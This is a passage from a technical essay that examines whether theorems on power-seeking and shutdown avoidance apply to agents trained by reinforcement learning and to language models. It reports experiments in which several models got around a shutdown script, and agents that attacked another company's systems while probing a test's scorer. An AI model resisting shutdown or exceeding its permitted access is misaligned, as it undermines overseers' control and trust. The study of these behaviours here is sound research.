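This never happens with the original rewards, because the right side is at least 0.9 and the highest reward is 0.7. The theorem guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown in at least two thirds of the 120 permutations, but here it does so in all of them.

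The theorem depends heavily on the restriction to non-negative rewards. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, so that they run from −1 to −0.3, going right gives a total reward of at most −3.1 and off gives at least −1, so shutdown is optimal in all 120 permutations. In the 2021 model, the same subtraction would change nothing, because the agent receives a reward at every step whether it is on or off. Engineers often give an agent a small penalty per step to make it finish quickly, and if the goal it learns has the same form, the theorem doesn't cover it.

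The result also still partly assumes optimality. The agent is optimal in training by definition of the compatible set, and afterwards it is optimal for whatever goal it has learned. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, accepts the result and describes it as analytic, not experimental, but writes that it moves the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it.

### Objections to the random draw

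In an online discussion of the paper, Turner objected that its assumptions don't describe the trained networks he cares about, such as language models. Krakovna replied that the result is about standard reinforcement learning and isn't meant for language models, although some version of it might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner couldn't find a formal assumption that excluded them until someone pointed out that fine-tuning uses a KL penalty. The theorem has no such penalty, and the penalty can block the exchange of rewards, as in the earlier example with two answers. Turner agreed that the theorem therefore wouldn't apply. Without the penalty, the question is again whether training picks a goal in anything like the way the theorem assumes.

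His evidence that it doesn't came from a simpler network that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese always lay in the top-right corner region. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Turner says he had predicted this mixture. A goal drawn at random from the compatible set could reward any square of a new maze, and most such goals would lead to neither the corner nor the cheese. A random draw was therefore unlikely to produce the network's behavior.

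Krakovna conceded that the compatible set doesn't predict how a network generalises. She claimed only that it predicts a tendency to seek power, and thought that whatever motives a network picks up from training would probably favour seeking power too. That may be right, but then the prediction rests on those motives, and the count of permutations adds little. Turner similarly still expected instrumental convergence from agents with realistic goals, but thought that this theorem offered no valid argument for it. Another participant defended Krakovna on a narrower point, arguing that a policy can be optimal for some reward function even if no part of the network represents that function, so the theorem doesn't depend on what the network looks like inside.

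Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the random draw with an example. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time can walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. If training constrained behaviour only in the exact situations it covered, each additional crime among the options would lower the chance of walking away. Thorstad argues that a learner who has learned that theft is wrong will apply this to a new kind of snake, and that current models generalise in this way, if imperfectly.

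This is a good argument against a uniform draw. It is essentially a point about function approximation, since a network can't change its response to garden snakes without affecting its response to albino ones. But it gives no reason to expect a model to accept shutdown. A model that has learned from thousands of tasks to get past whatever interrupts its work could just as easily carry that over to a shutdown notice. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) deals with the opposite case, an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, and how fragile that behaviour is.

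### Power without a reward on every state

The philosopher Christian Tarsney keeps the assumption of optimality but drops the MDP. In the decision trees of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states have no rewards. The agent can have any utility function over the final outcomes, and it maximises expected utility.

Tarsney also makes weaker assumptions about the distribution of goals than that it is uniform. The distribution must be symmetric, so that permuting a utility function's values among outcomes doesn't change its probability. It also mustn't rule out any region of utility functions, and the chance of complete indifference must be zero. An agent with more power can bring about more lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney compares two branches of a tree in four ways.

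| The more powerful branch offers | What follows for a random agent |
|---|---|
| every lottery of the other branch, and more | it is more likely than not to take this branch |
| every lottery of the other, with room to spare in every direction | it takes this branch with probability 1 |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | it is at least as likely to take this branch |
| a relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | it is more likely than not to take this branch |

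In the five-state example, only the third row applies. Relabelling off as A puts the left route's single outcome among those of the right route. Tarsney's result then guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to go right as left. The actual probability of going right is two thirds if there are no ties. He shows why no stronger guarantee holds in general. Suppose one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch has more options, and one of them is a relabelled copy of the first branch. Yet the agent takes the second branch exactly when it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which has probability 1/2.

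The first row gives some support to the claim that survival is useful for most goals. If an agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, and the result is the same as if it had been off, then by staying on it can still get any outcome that shutdown would give it. Tarsney calls this assumption idealised. The agent in the five-state example has no such option, because going right commits it to A or B.

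He then proves that no way of ranking every pair of branches by power can work. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice and leaves the others with a probability of 1/4 each. The other lets it raise one outcome to 3/7 and leaves the rest at 1/7 each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 6/7 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/4 from the first and 3/7 from the second. Which branch most agents choose therefore depends on whether goals are mostly easy or mostly hard to satisfy, and the symmetry assumption does not determine which. The widely spaced rewards had a similar effect in the five-state example.

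Tarsney concludes that such results are most predictive for agents with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Nearly every goal favours gaining such power, unless the alternatives are already good or gaining it requires large sacrifices. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, he thinks convergence may have little predictive value. He doesn't argue that the goals of real systems are random, and power as he defines it needn't come at anyone's expense. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggests, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

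### Testing the new assumptions

Each theorem now rests on an assumption that one could test on networks trained with PPO.

| Result | Assumption removed | Assumption added | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargetability | The policy is optimal | Permuting the rewards redirects training away from the smaller set of outcomes | Retrain on each permutation, with several random seeds, and count the endings |
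| Training-compatible goals | The agent pursues the training reward | Training picks a compatible goal at random | Train many seeds on one reward, then offer each frozen network a shutdown option somewhere unfamiliar |
| Tarsney's power relations | Rewards on the states of an MDP | Expected-utility maximisation with symmetrically distributed goals | Give a network the utilities as an input, then add options to one branch and see whether it takes that branch less often |

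The first test takes little compute in the five-state example. Ten seeds for each of 120 permutations make 1,200 short runs, and the widely spaced rewards need another 1,200. If PPO settles on off before it has learned to choose in hub, the second batch will contain more shutdowns than the first. For training-compatible goals, a useful test would vary the number of states that the agent can keep revisiting. The theorem's minimum shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 9/10 for 1, 2 and 9 such states. Agreement between seeds may be more informative than the average, because networks with the same training should often disagree if their goals are drawn at random. If fifty seeds all accept shutdown, or all avoid it, something other than chance is determining the goal.

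The test of Tarsney's assumption would probably expose the same weakness as the first test. A utility maximiser can ignore a terrible option added to a branch, but the option hurts an agent that still chooses partly at random, so that agent may start to avoid the branch.

Recent experiments on shutdown don't run these tests. Thorstad describes 2026 work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement learning agents in small gridworlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the episode. Their reward encourages the agent to vary the length of its episodes while collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. The agents came close to the optimum on both counts, which shows that the choice of reward can train away a preference for longer episodes, at least on that scale. But Cullen and colleagues designed this reward for the purpose, so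 the result isn't evidence of what most rewards would do. The drawback, Thorstad points out, is that such an agent goes on choosing short episodes half the time, however many coins a longer one would bring.

Most of the other evidence concerns language models. In an experiment that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026, thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. By Thorstad's account, three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that the three models they tested stopped resisting when the instruction also explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. Some of what looked like self-preservation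 may therefore have been confusion about conflicting instructions.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) examines how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviour, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any trajectory into a test of shutdown. Both cite the 2021 theorem. Evaluations of finished models can reveal a dangerous tendency whether or not any of these theorems is true. They can't test the counts, because the theorems are about what one training process would do with many different rewards. Thirteen models come from different processes, each with its own data, its own rewards and usually its own company.

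## Do trained networks come close to optimal policies?

In the five-state example at $\gamma=0.9$, the route to the off state falls 0.36 short of the optimal value, so a shutdown theorem constrains an agent only once training has brought it closer to optimal than that. Theorists have proved that several learning algorithms eventually reach the optimal value, but mostly for agents that use tables rather than neural networks. The best evidence for neural networks comes from games that researchers made small enough to solve exactly, and the evidence for language models is indirect.

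### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning stores an estimate of the optimal action value for every state and action. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the program adjusts one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the table is finite, the rewards are bounded, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. The proof also requires that the step sizes for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

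Even if the agent picks actions at random in hub, the update takes the maximum over the action values there, so the estimate for hub still approaches 6.4 and the estimate for going right ends up higher than the estimate for going left.

The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Suppose the agent stays in off, where each visit updates the estimate of 6.0 with the step sizes above. The $n$th update multiplies the remaining error by $1-0.1/n$. Halving the initial error takes about 500 visits, and reducing it to a tenth takes about five billion. A constant step size of 1 would reduce it to a tenth in only 22 visits, because the example has no randomness to average out. Turner was therefore right that engineers have algorithms with convergence proofs, but such an algorithm can still have a large error after any realistic amount of training.

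### The misleading gradient, followed to the end

PPO belongs to a different family, which adjusts the policy directly. The simplest member stores a number $\theta(s,a)$ for every state and action, and makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. This is a softmax policy. The exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

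where $d(s)$ is the share of discounted visits that go to $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action under the current policy. An excellent action gets a tiny update if the agent rarely visits the state or rarely takes the action.

The PPO update worked out by hand earlier pushed an agent that chose evenly in start and hub towards shutdown. To see where this leads, let $p$ be the probability of going right in start and $q$ the probability of choosing A in hub. The value from start is

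$$V=5.4\,(1-p)+p\,(1.71+4.05\,q)$$

If the updates are very small, $p$ and $q$ change at rates proportional to

$$[p(1-p)]^2\,(4.05\,q-3.69)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4.05\,p\,[q(1-q)]^2$$

The first rate is negative until $q$ reaches 0.91. The second is proportional to $p$, so learning in hub slows as the agent goes there less often. Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating gives the path of $p$ against $q$. Starting from 0.5, $p$ falls to 0.23 by the time $q$ reaches 0.91. Then the gradient in start reverses, $p$ rises again, and the policy approaches the optimum.

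The low point depends heavily on the starting conditions. The table also shows the natural policy gradient, which cancels the factors $d(s)$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$, so each number changes in proportion to the advantage alone.

| Starting conditions | Lowest $p$, ordinary gradient | Lowest $p$, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Even choices, every episode begins in start | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Even choices, episodes begin in all five states equally often | 0.43 | 0.41 |
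| A chosen 10% of the time in hub, every episode begins in start | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.16 |

With exact gradients, even the agent in the last row eventually recovers under the ordinary gradient, but its learning in hub is about ten thousand times slower than at first. If a program instead estimated the gradient from batches of 2,000 episodes, nine batches out of ten would contain no visit to hub, and the training curve would look flat at 5.40.

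Policy iteration, a planning method that Chi and colleagues describe alongside value iteration, takes two rounds. Each round computes the value of the current policy in every state and then switches to the best action in all states at once. The first round changes the action in start to "left" and in hub to "A". This raises the value of hub to 6.4, so the second round changes the action in start to "right". The method needs the transition probabilities, which let it improve the action in hub without sending the agent there.

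### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The recovery in the table is an example of a general result. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that gradient ascent on a softmax table converges to an optimal policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed that the shortfall after $t$ updates is at most a constant divided by $t$. Both results assume exact gradients and training episodes that can begin in any state.

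Mei and colleagues use a counterexample to show that the assumption about starting states matters. In it, each state leads only back to itself. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient there is always zero, and the policy can permanently settle on a bad action in that state. The same problem can arise when an agent's own policy steers it away from a state, as the last row of the table shows.

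The lower the probability of an optimal action falls during training, the larger the constant in their bound. They illustrate this with a choice among three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, gradient ascent is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. The second-best action then gets larger updates than the best one because the policy tries it five times as often. Once the second-best action dominates, updates to the best one are small because they scale with its advantage, only about 0.1, multiplied by its very small probability.

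Mei and colleagues also analyse a common remedy, an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. It makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a different policy. For example, if an agent chooses once between rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 and the bonus has strength 0.1, the best policy under the modified objective picks the better option only 73% of the time. The worse option could be shutdown, and even a perfectly trained agent would choose it in about a quarter of cases. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off after a while or reducing it gradually, but say that much work remains on the problem.

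How bad the constant can get is the subject of Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They construct an MDP with at most three actions per state, an even initial policy, exact gradients, and episodes that begin in every state equally often. Even so, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

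$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that they don't specify. The result needs $\gamma$ above 0.96, a small step size, and a number of states that is at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$.

The construction is a long chain of main states. In each one, the agent can leave for a guaranteed reward of about half the optimal value, or take the optimal action, which is better only if the agent also acts well in the states further along. At first it doesn't, so the probability of the optimal action falls until the agent has learned what to do two states further along. The number of updates needed to learn each main state is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed for the state learned two places earlier. If the first state takes 1,000 updates,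 then, ignoring constants, the states learned two, four and six places later take at least 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

The lower bound from Li and colleagues refutes the inference from "provably converges" to "will be near-optimal after training", on which Turner's argument from convergence proofs relied. The bound comes from a specially constructed MDP, so it doesn't show that ordinary tasks are this hard. Ngo had objected that the proofs don't cover networks. The lower bound is in one way more damaging, because it concerns the setting that the proofs do cover.

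This bound does not apply to the natural policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within $\epsilon$ of optimal after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, however many states there are. In the five-state example, it needs at most 556 updates to come within 0.36 of optimal. Li and colleagues note that PPO builds on this method and think the contrast may help explain why PPO does better in practice. That is plausible, but Agarwal and colleagues' result assumes exact advantages in every state, and PPO has to estimate them from the states its agent visited.

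### What a network takes away

Agarwal and colleagues show that value is not a concave function of the policy's parameters even in a table, so general optimisation theory does not rule out gradient ascent stopping at a bad policy. But when the table's parameters are the action probabilities themselves and training covers the states that an optimal policy visits, any point where the gradient vanishes is a nearly optimal policy. This may no longer hold when states share weights.

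Suppose that A lies to the right of hub, and that a single number $r$ sets the probability of turning right in both start and hub. The optimal policy is now available, at $r=1$. The value from start is

$$V=5.4-3.69\,r+4.05\,r^2$$

which falls until $r=0.456$ and rises afterwards. Gradient ascent from $r=0.5$ leads to A and a value of 5.76. From $r=0.4$ it leads to off and a value of 5.40, and no amount of further training with exact gradients gets the agent out. With a separate number for each state, an agent that starts from the same probabilities recovers. When A lay to the left of hub instead, in the example at the start, the shared weight couldn't represent the optimal policy at all. So a network can fail to reach the optimum because it can't express it, or because the path from its initial weights leads somewhere else.

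Agarwal and colleagues have a guarantee for policies that apply a softmax to a linear function of fixed features. Leaving out constants, the shortfall of the natural policy gradient after $T$ updates is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}+D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}$$

The second term vanishes with enough training, but the first doesn't. $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error from having limited data, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared error that remains even with the best possible fit. The factor $D$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training does, and $\kappa$ depends on the features. At $\gamma=0.9$, the numerator under the root has to be below about 0.00013 before the bound rules out shutdown in the five-state example. A state that training rarely visits,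 like hub, can make $D$ very large, so the theorem may give no useful guarantee about a network's choice in start even if the network fits its training data very well.

Q-learning loses more, because its estimates can grow without limit even when a linear function can represent the correct values exactly. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives an example of this in which every reward is zero. A simpler example with two states shows how it happens. One weight $w$ determines both value estimates, which are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, and the second state always follows the first. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. An update in the first state moves $w$ towards $\gamma\cdot2w$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a step size of 0.1, each such update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so 100 of them make $w$ about 2,200 times as large.

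The divergence depends on which states the program updates. If the episode ends after the second state and the program updates that state as often as the first, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by about 0.65 and the estimates shrink to 0. Q-learning can diverge because it can learn from data that a different policy collected, in which the balance of states may be wrong. DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, uses techniques that stabilize training, but they don't restore the tabular convergence proof. PPO largely avoids this failure because it trains on data from its current policy. Neither algorithm is guaranteed in general to find an optimal policy with a deep network.

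### Benchmarks with known optima

Without a guarantee that a trained network is near-optimal, one could measure how close it comes, but nobody knows the optimal score in a typical benchmark. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) shortened benchmarks until a program could list every state, which let them compute the optimal value of each MDP exactly. Their collection, BRIDGE, has 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen levels and 33 from small gridworlds. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and the number of states ranges from tens to tens of millions.

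PPO and DQN each trained for five million steps on each of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them, DQN in 117, and at least one of the two in 119. Both failed in the other 36.

The results were far better than worst-case theory predicts for agents that explore at random. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps of experience, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues computed how good each action is if the agent then chooses all later actions with equal probability. In about two thirds of the MDPs, always taking the best action by that measure is optimal.

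| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO reached the optimum | PPO didn't | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

The five-state example belongs in the bottom row, because the greedy choice in start is shutdown.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this observation into a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes the episode with random play $m$ times for each sequence, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average. Looking two actions ahead solves the five-state example, because one of the sequences it tries is "right, then A". If there are $A$ actions and an episode lasts $T$ steps, GORP uses $T^2A^k m$ steps of experience. They write this as $T^2A^H$, where

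$$H=k+\log_A m$$

for the cheapest $k$ and $m$ that find an optimal policy at least half the time. They call $H$ the effective horizon, a different quantity from $1/(1-\gamma)$, which has the same name. With three actions, one step of lookahead and 81 random continuations, $H$ is 5, and an episode of 50 steps costs about 600,000 steps of experience.

On the MDPs that PPO solved, the number of steps this formula predicts had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. For comparison, the correlation between the numbers of steps that PPO and DQN needed was 0.77. A threshold on the formula also correctly predicted in 86% of cases whether PPO would succeed. The measure did less well on reward shaping, in which engineers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In 77 reshaped gridworlds, its correlation with the change in the amount of training needed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35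 for DQN, while an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

This is the best evidence in the dispute for Shah's first approximation. In most of these environments, a standard algorithm with no special exploration found a policy that earned exactly the optimal total reward from the starting state, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues defined success. But in a deterministic game that always begins the same way, an agent can do this by memorising one sequence of actions, as they acknowledge. Its policy may be poor everywhere off that path, whereas an optimal policy in Turner's theorem is also optimal in states the agent never reaches.

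The failures also suggest that the errors lean in one direction. Random play undervalues branches where the agent needs skill later on. Across the 120 permutations of the original rewards at $\gamma=0.9$, acting greedily on the random policy's values agrees with the optimal policy in 108. In the other 12, it goes to off when the optimal policy goes right. This reduces the number of permutations that avoid shutdown from 80 to 68, which is still a majority. With the widely spaced rewards, the majority is reversed, as it was for the learner that settles on an action in start while still choosing at random in hub. If deep RL mostly improves on random play by a step or two, as Laidlaw and colleagues suspect, a theorem about trained agents needs to model this bias, which a tolerance $\epsilon$ that treats errors in both directions alike does not capture.

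### From short deterministic games to larger ones

Exact solutions aren't available for full-length games, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared GORP with PPO and DQN on deterministic versions of seven complete Atari games. GORP beat both in two games, and at least one of them in three more. The comparison can't show whether any of the three algorithms comes close to optimal play.

Random environments are a harder test because an agent can no longer memorise a sequence of actions and has to respond to states it hasn't seen. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach with an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores at random, fits a function to the random policy's action values, and improves those values with a few steps of value iteration. SQIRL's results were about as similar to those of PPO and DQN as PPO's and DQN's were to each other.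 In some environments SQIRL failed where PPO or DQN succeeded, so deep RL can do more than this simple algorithm, though how much more is unclear.

Other evidence from large benchmarks suggests that agents fall well short of the optimum. Castro cites work in which just switching the optimiser that updates DQN's weights from RMSProp to Adam improved its scores significantly, so the original agent wasn't optimal. He also notes that changing hyperparameters and training length can change how algorithms rank, which wouldn't happen if they all reached the same maximum.

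Castro's examples also show that a policy is optimal only for a particular reward function. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to lie between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1. If one route in a game gives 1,000 points once and another gives 1 point ten times, the optimal policy for the clipped reward takes the second route and scores 10 instead of 1,000. An engineer who saw only the game score would conclude that training had failed, even though the policy was optimal for the reward it was trained on.

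### Does RL teach language models anything new?

Nobody can list the states of a language model's task, so researchers ask the weaker question of whether reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities. For mathematics problems with checkable answers, the optimal policy answers every solvable problem correctly every time, and the question is how far training can move a model toward that policy.

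Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon can be computed from any exploration policy. They recomputed it for 82 of the MDPs, using a pretrained policy instead of random play, and the new values predicted how much pretraining changed the amount of experience PPO needed. Pretraining also gives a language model its initial exploration policy. If the base model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct answer to reinforce.

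*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Each model tried a problem $k$ times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but with many attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. The paper concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has.

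Training can improve a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves eight of them on 90% of its attempts but never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the average number solved rises from 1 to 7.2. With fifty attempts per problem, the base model solves an average of 9.9 problems at least once, and the trained model solves 8. Training has reinforced the successes it sampled, but the model has lost the ability to solve two problems that the optimal policy would still solve.

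Counting many attempts can overstate a model's ability, because the model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the base models' apparent ability may therefore come from lucky answers with bad reasoning.

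Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disputed the conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty whose reference model was occasionally reset. They reported that the trained model beat its base model across different numbers of attempts, including on tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it had. Both sides could be right about their own experiments, because short training may mostly redistribute probability among answers the base model already gives, while longer training on varied tasks may change the model enough for it to reach further answers.

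This fits Turner's account of reward as something that strengthens computations the network already performs, and it counts against predicting that a network will follow the optimal policy after short training. The longer runs give Shah's approximation some support, since they suggest that policies get closer to optimal with more training. But none of these experiments measures how far the policies remain from optimal, and the models were much smaller than the frontier systems of 2026. The experiments also provide no evidence about shutdown, because solving a mathematics problem involves no choice between continuing and stopping.

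### Do trained agents pursue the score?

How close a trained agent's policy comes to optimal is a separate question from what the agent pursues. In BRIDGE, a network may earn the maximum score by repeating one memorised sequence of button presses, without representing the score at all. Conversely, an agent whose only goal is a high score can be bad at getting one.

The evaluation organisation METR investigated OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems during a security test. It judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

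That is better evidence of attention to scoring than a model's refusal or consent in a conversation, because it comes from what the agents did. It makes Turner's 2022 account, in which training reinforces thoughts about the rubbish and never about the button, harder to apply to agents like these. But it doesn't show whether the agents valued the score for its own sake. An agent that only wants to complete its assignment also has a reason to study the scorer if the scorer determines what counts as complete. To count as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, an agent would have to value the score above completing the task.

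Researchers could separate the two motives by swapping the rewards of A and B after training, provided the agent also receives a reliable description of the current rewards as input. An agent that pursues reward would then switch to B, and one that has learned to like A wouldn't. The result would be harder to interpret with a language model, since the model may treat any score it learns about as a statement of what its users want. Researchers would also have to convince it that the users want A and that nobody will correct the score.

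## When the agent cannot see the full state

A network trained as well as possible on its inputs can still fall short of the optimal policy, because the inputs may leave out part of the state. In the shutdown theorem of Turner and colleagues, the policy is a function of the true state. A camera image, a game screen or a transcript usually contains less than the full state.

### Observations and beliefs

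A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two things to an MDP: a set of observations, and a function $O$ that gives the probability of each observation in each state after each action. The states change and produce rewards as before, but the agent receives only the observations. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and revise it by Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

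$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent in hub doesn't know which of two doors leads to A, and a sign names the right door 80% of the time. Its belief moves from 50/50 to 80/20 when it reads the sign, and to 94/6 if a second, independent sign agrees.

The belief contains everything in the history that bears on future rewards, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and Bellman's equation still holds. But the shutdown theorem doesn't automatically carry over, because beliefs form a continuum rather than a finite set, and the reward of a belief must be the average of the rewards of the states it covers. If step 4 of the proof gave the 50/50 belief a higher reward than either certain belief, no reward function on the underlying states could produce those rewards.

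Many agents keep no belief and react only to the latest observation. Castro points out, citing a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, that such policies are generally not optimal. The best of them may also have to randomise, which is never necessary in an MDP. The agent in the first worked example, which has a single weight for start and hub, in effect can't tell the two states apart. Suppose A lies to the left of hub as before, but off now pays 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, always going left earns 0 and always going right earns 1.71. Going left with probability 0.29 in both states earns 2.05. An agent that remembers whether it has already moved earns 5.76.

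Planning is much harder when an agent has to remember past observations. An agent with two actions that receives one of two observations after each decision can face 1,023 different observation histories over ten decisions, which allows $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{308}$. Clever algorithms avoid checking them all, but they can save only so much computation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof by Fern and colleagues that choosing the best action in a hidden-goal MDP, where an assistant helps someone whose goal it can't see, is PSPACE-complete even when the dynamics are deterministic. This means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems. A hidden goal is one kind of hidden state, so exact planning in POMDPs in general is at least as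 hard. By comparison, one sweep of value iteration in an ordinary MDP takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

### The hidden doors

Suppose there are no signs in hub, and the two doors look the same. The agent knows all five rewards, but each door is equally likely to lead to A. Whichever it picks, it ends in A half the time, so going right is better than going left when

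$$(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{hub}}+\gamma\,\frac{r_A+r_B}{2}\;>\;r_{\text{off}}$$

With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the mean of the left side, which is $1/2$ at every $\gamma$. When the agent could see where the doors led, the probability was $1/2+\gamma/6$. The extra $\gamma/6$ came entirely from being able to pick the better of two endings.

With the original rewards and $\gamma=0.9$, going right is now worth about 3.7 from start, compared with 5.4 for going to off, so shutdown is optimal. Near $\gamma=1$, the counts over permutations are the same as for the learner that still picked at random in hub, and shutdown is optimal for most permutations when the rewards are widely spaced. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem doesn't assume full observation, but this agent doesn't meet the theorem's retargetability condition.

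Partial information gives a result in between. If a sign in hub is right with probability $q$, going right is optimal with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma\,(2q-1)}{6}$$

which is 0.59 for $q=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent can instead spend one extra step in hub to look behind the doors, the probability is at least $1/2+\gamma^2/6$, or 0.635 at $\gamma=0.9$, close to the 0.65 of an agent that sees everything. So the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if finding out is impossible or expensive. An engineer who wants to apply the theorem to a robot with a poor camera should ask what the robot could learn by looking around.

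### What counts as the state in Atari

Engineers often leave the state undefined too. Castro examines this for the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games. In practice, the software repeats each chosen action for four frames, merges the last two, and stacks the four most recent merged images, so the network's input spans about 15 frames, roughly a quarter of a second of play. Castro concludes that each image is an observation rather than the state, and that skipping and stacking frames are ways to cope with partial observability.

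His experiments trained DQN with five random seeds per setting. Changing the number of skipped or stacked frames altered the learning curves substantially, which he takes as a sign that the games are not MDPs when each screen is treated as a state. Stacking is better evidence for this than skipping, which could affect scores even if a single screen showed the full state. Skipping changes how often the agent acts, and therefore how far ahead it looks in game time at a given discount factor.

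Other settings change the problem the agent solves. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 hides part of the reward from the agent, so Castro describes rewards as partially observable too. By default, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the training episode whenever the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium don't. Castro found that this choice can have a large effect on performance.

This choice determines how the agent values losing a life. Suppose a player can gain 10 points by sacrificing a life, after which the rest of the game is worth 50, or can play safely for 55. If the episode continues after the sacrifice, sacrificing is optimal because it yields 60 points in total. If the episode ends, sacrificing yields only 10, so playing safely is optimal. Two engineers who train the same algorithm on the same game with different libraries could therefore disagree about whether it learns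 to avoid a kind of shutdown.

The paper that introduced DQN also defined a state made up of every screen and action so far, which is Markov in principle. Castro notes that this state is purely a theoretical construct. Language models come much closer to using the full history.

| Possible state | Atari agent | Chatbot | Markov? |
|---|---|---|---|
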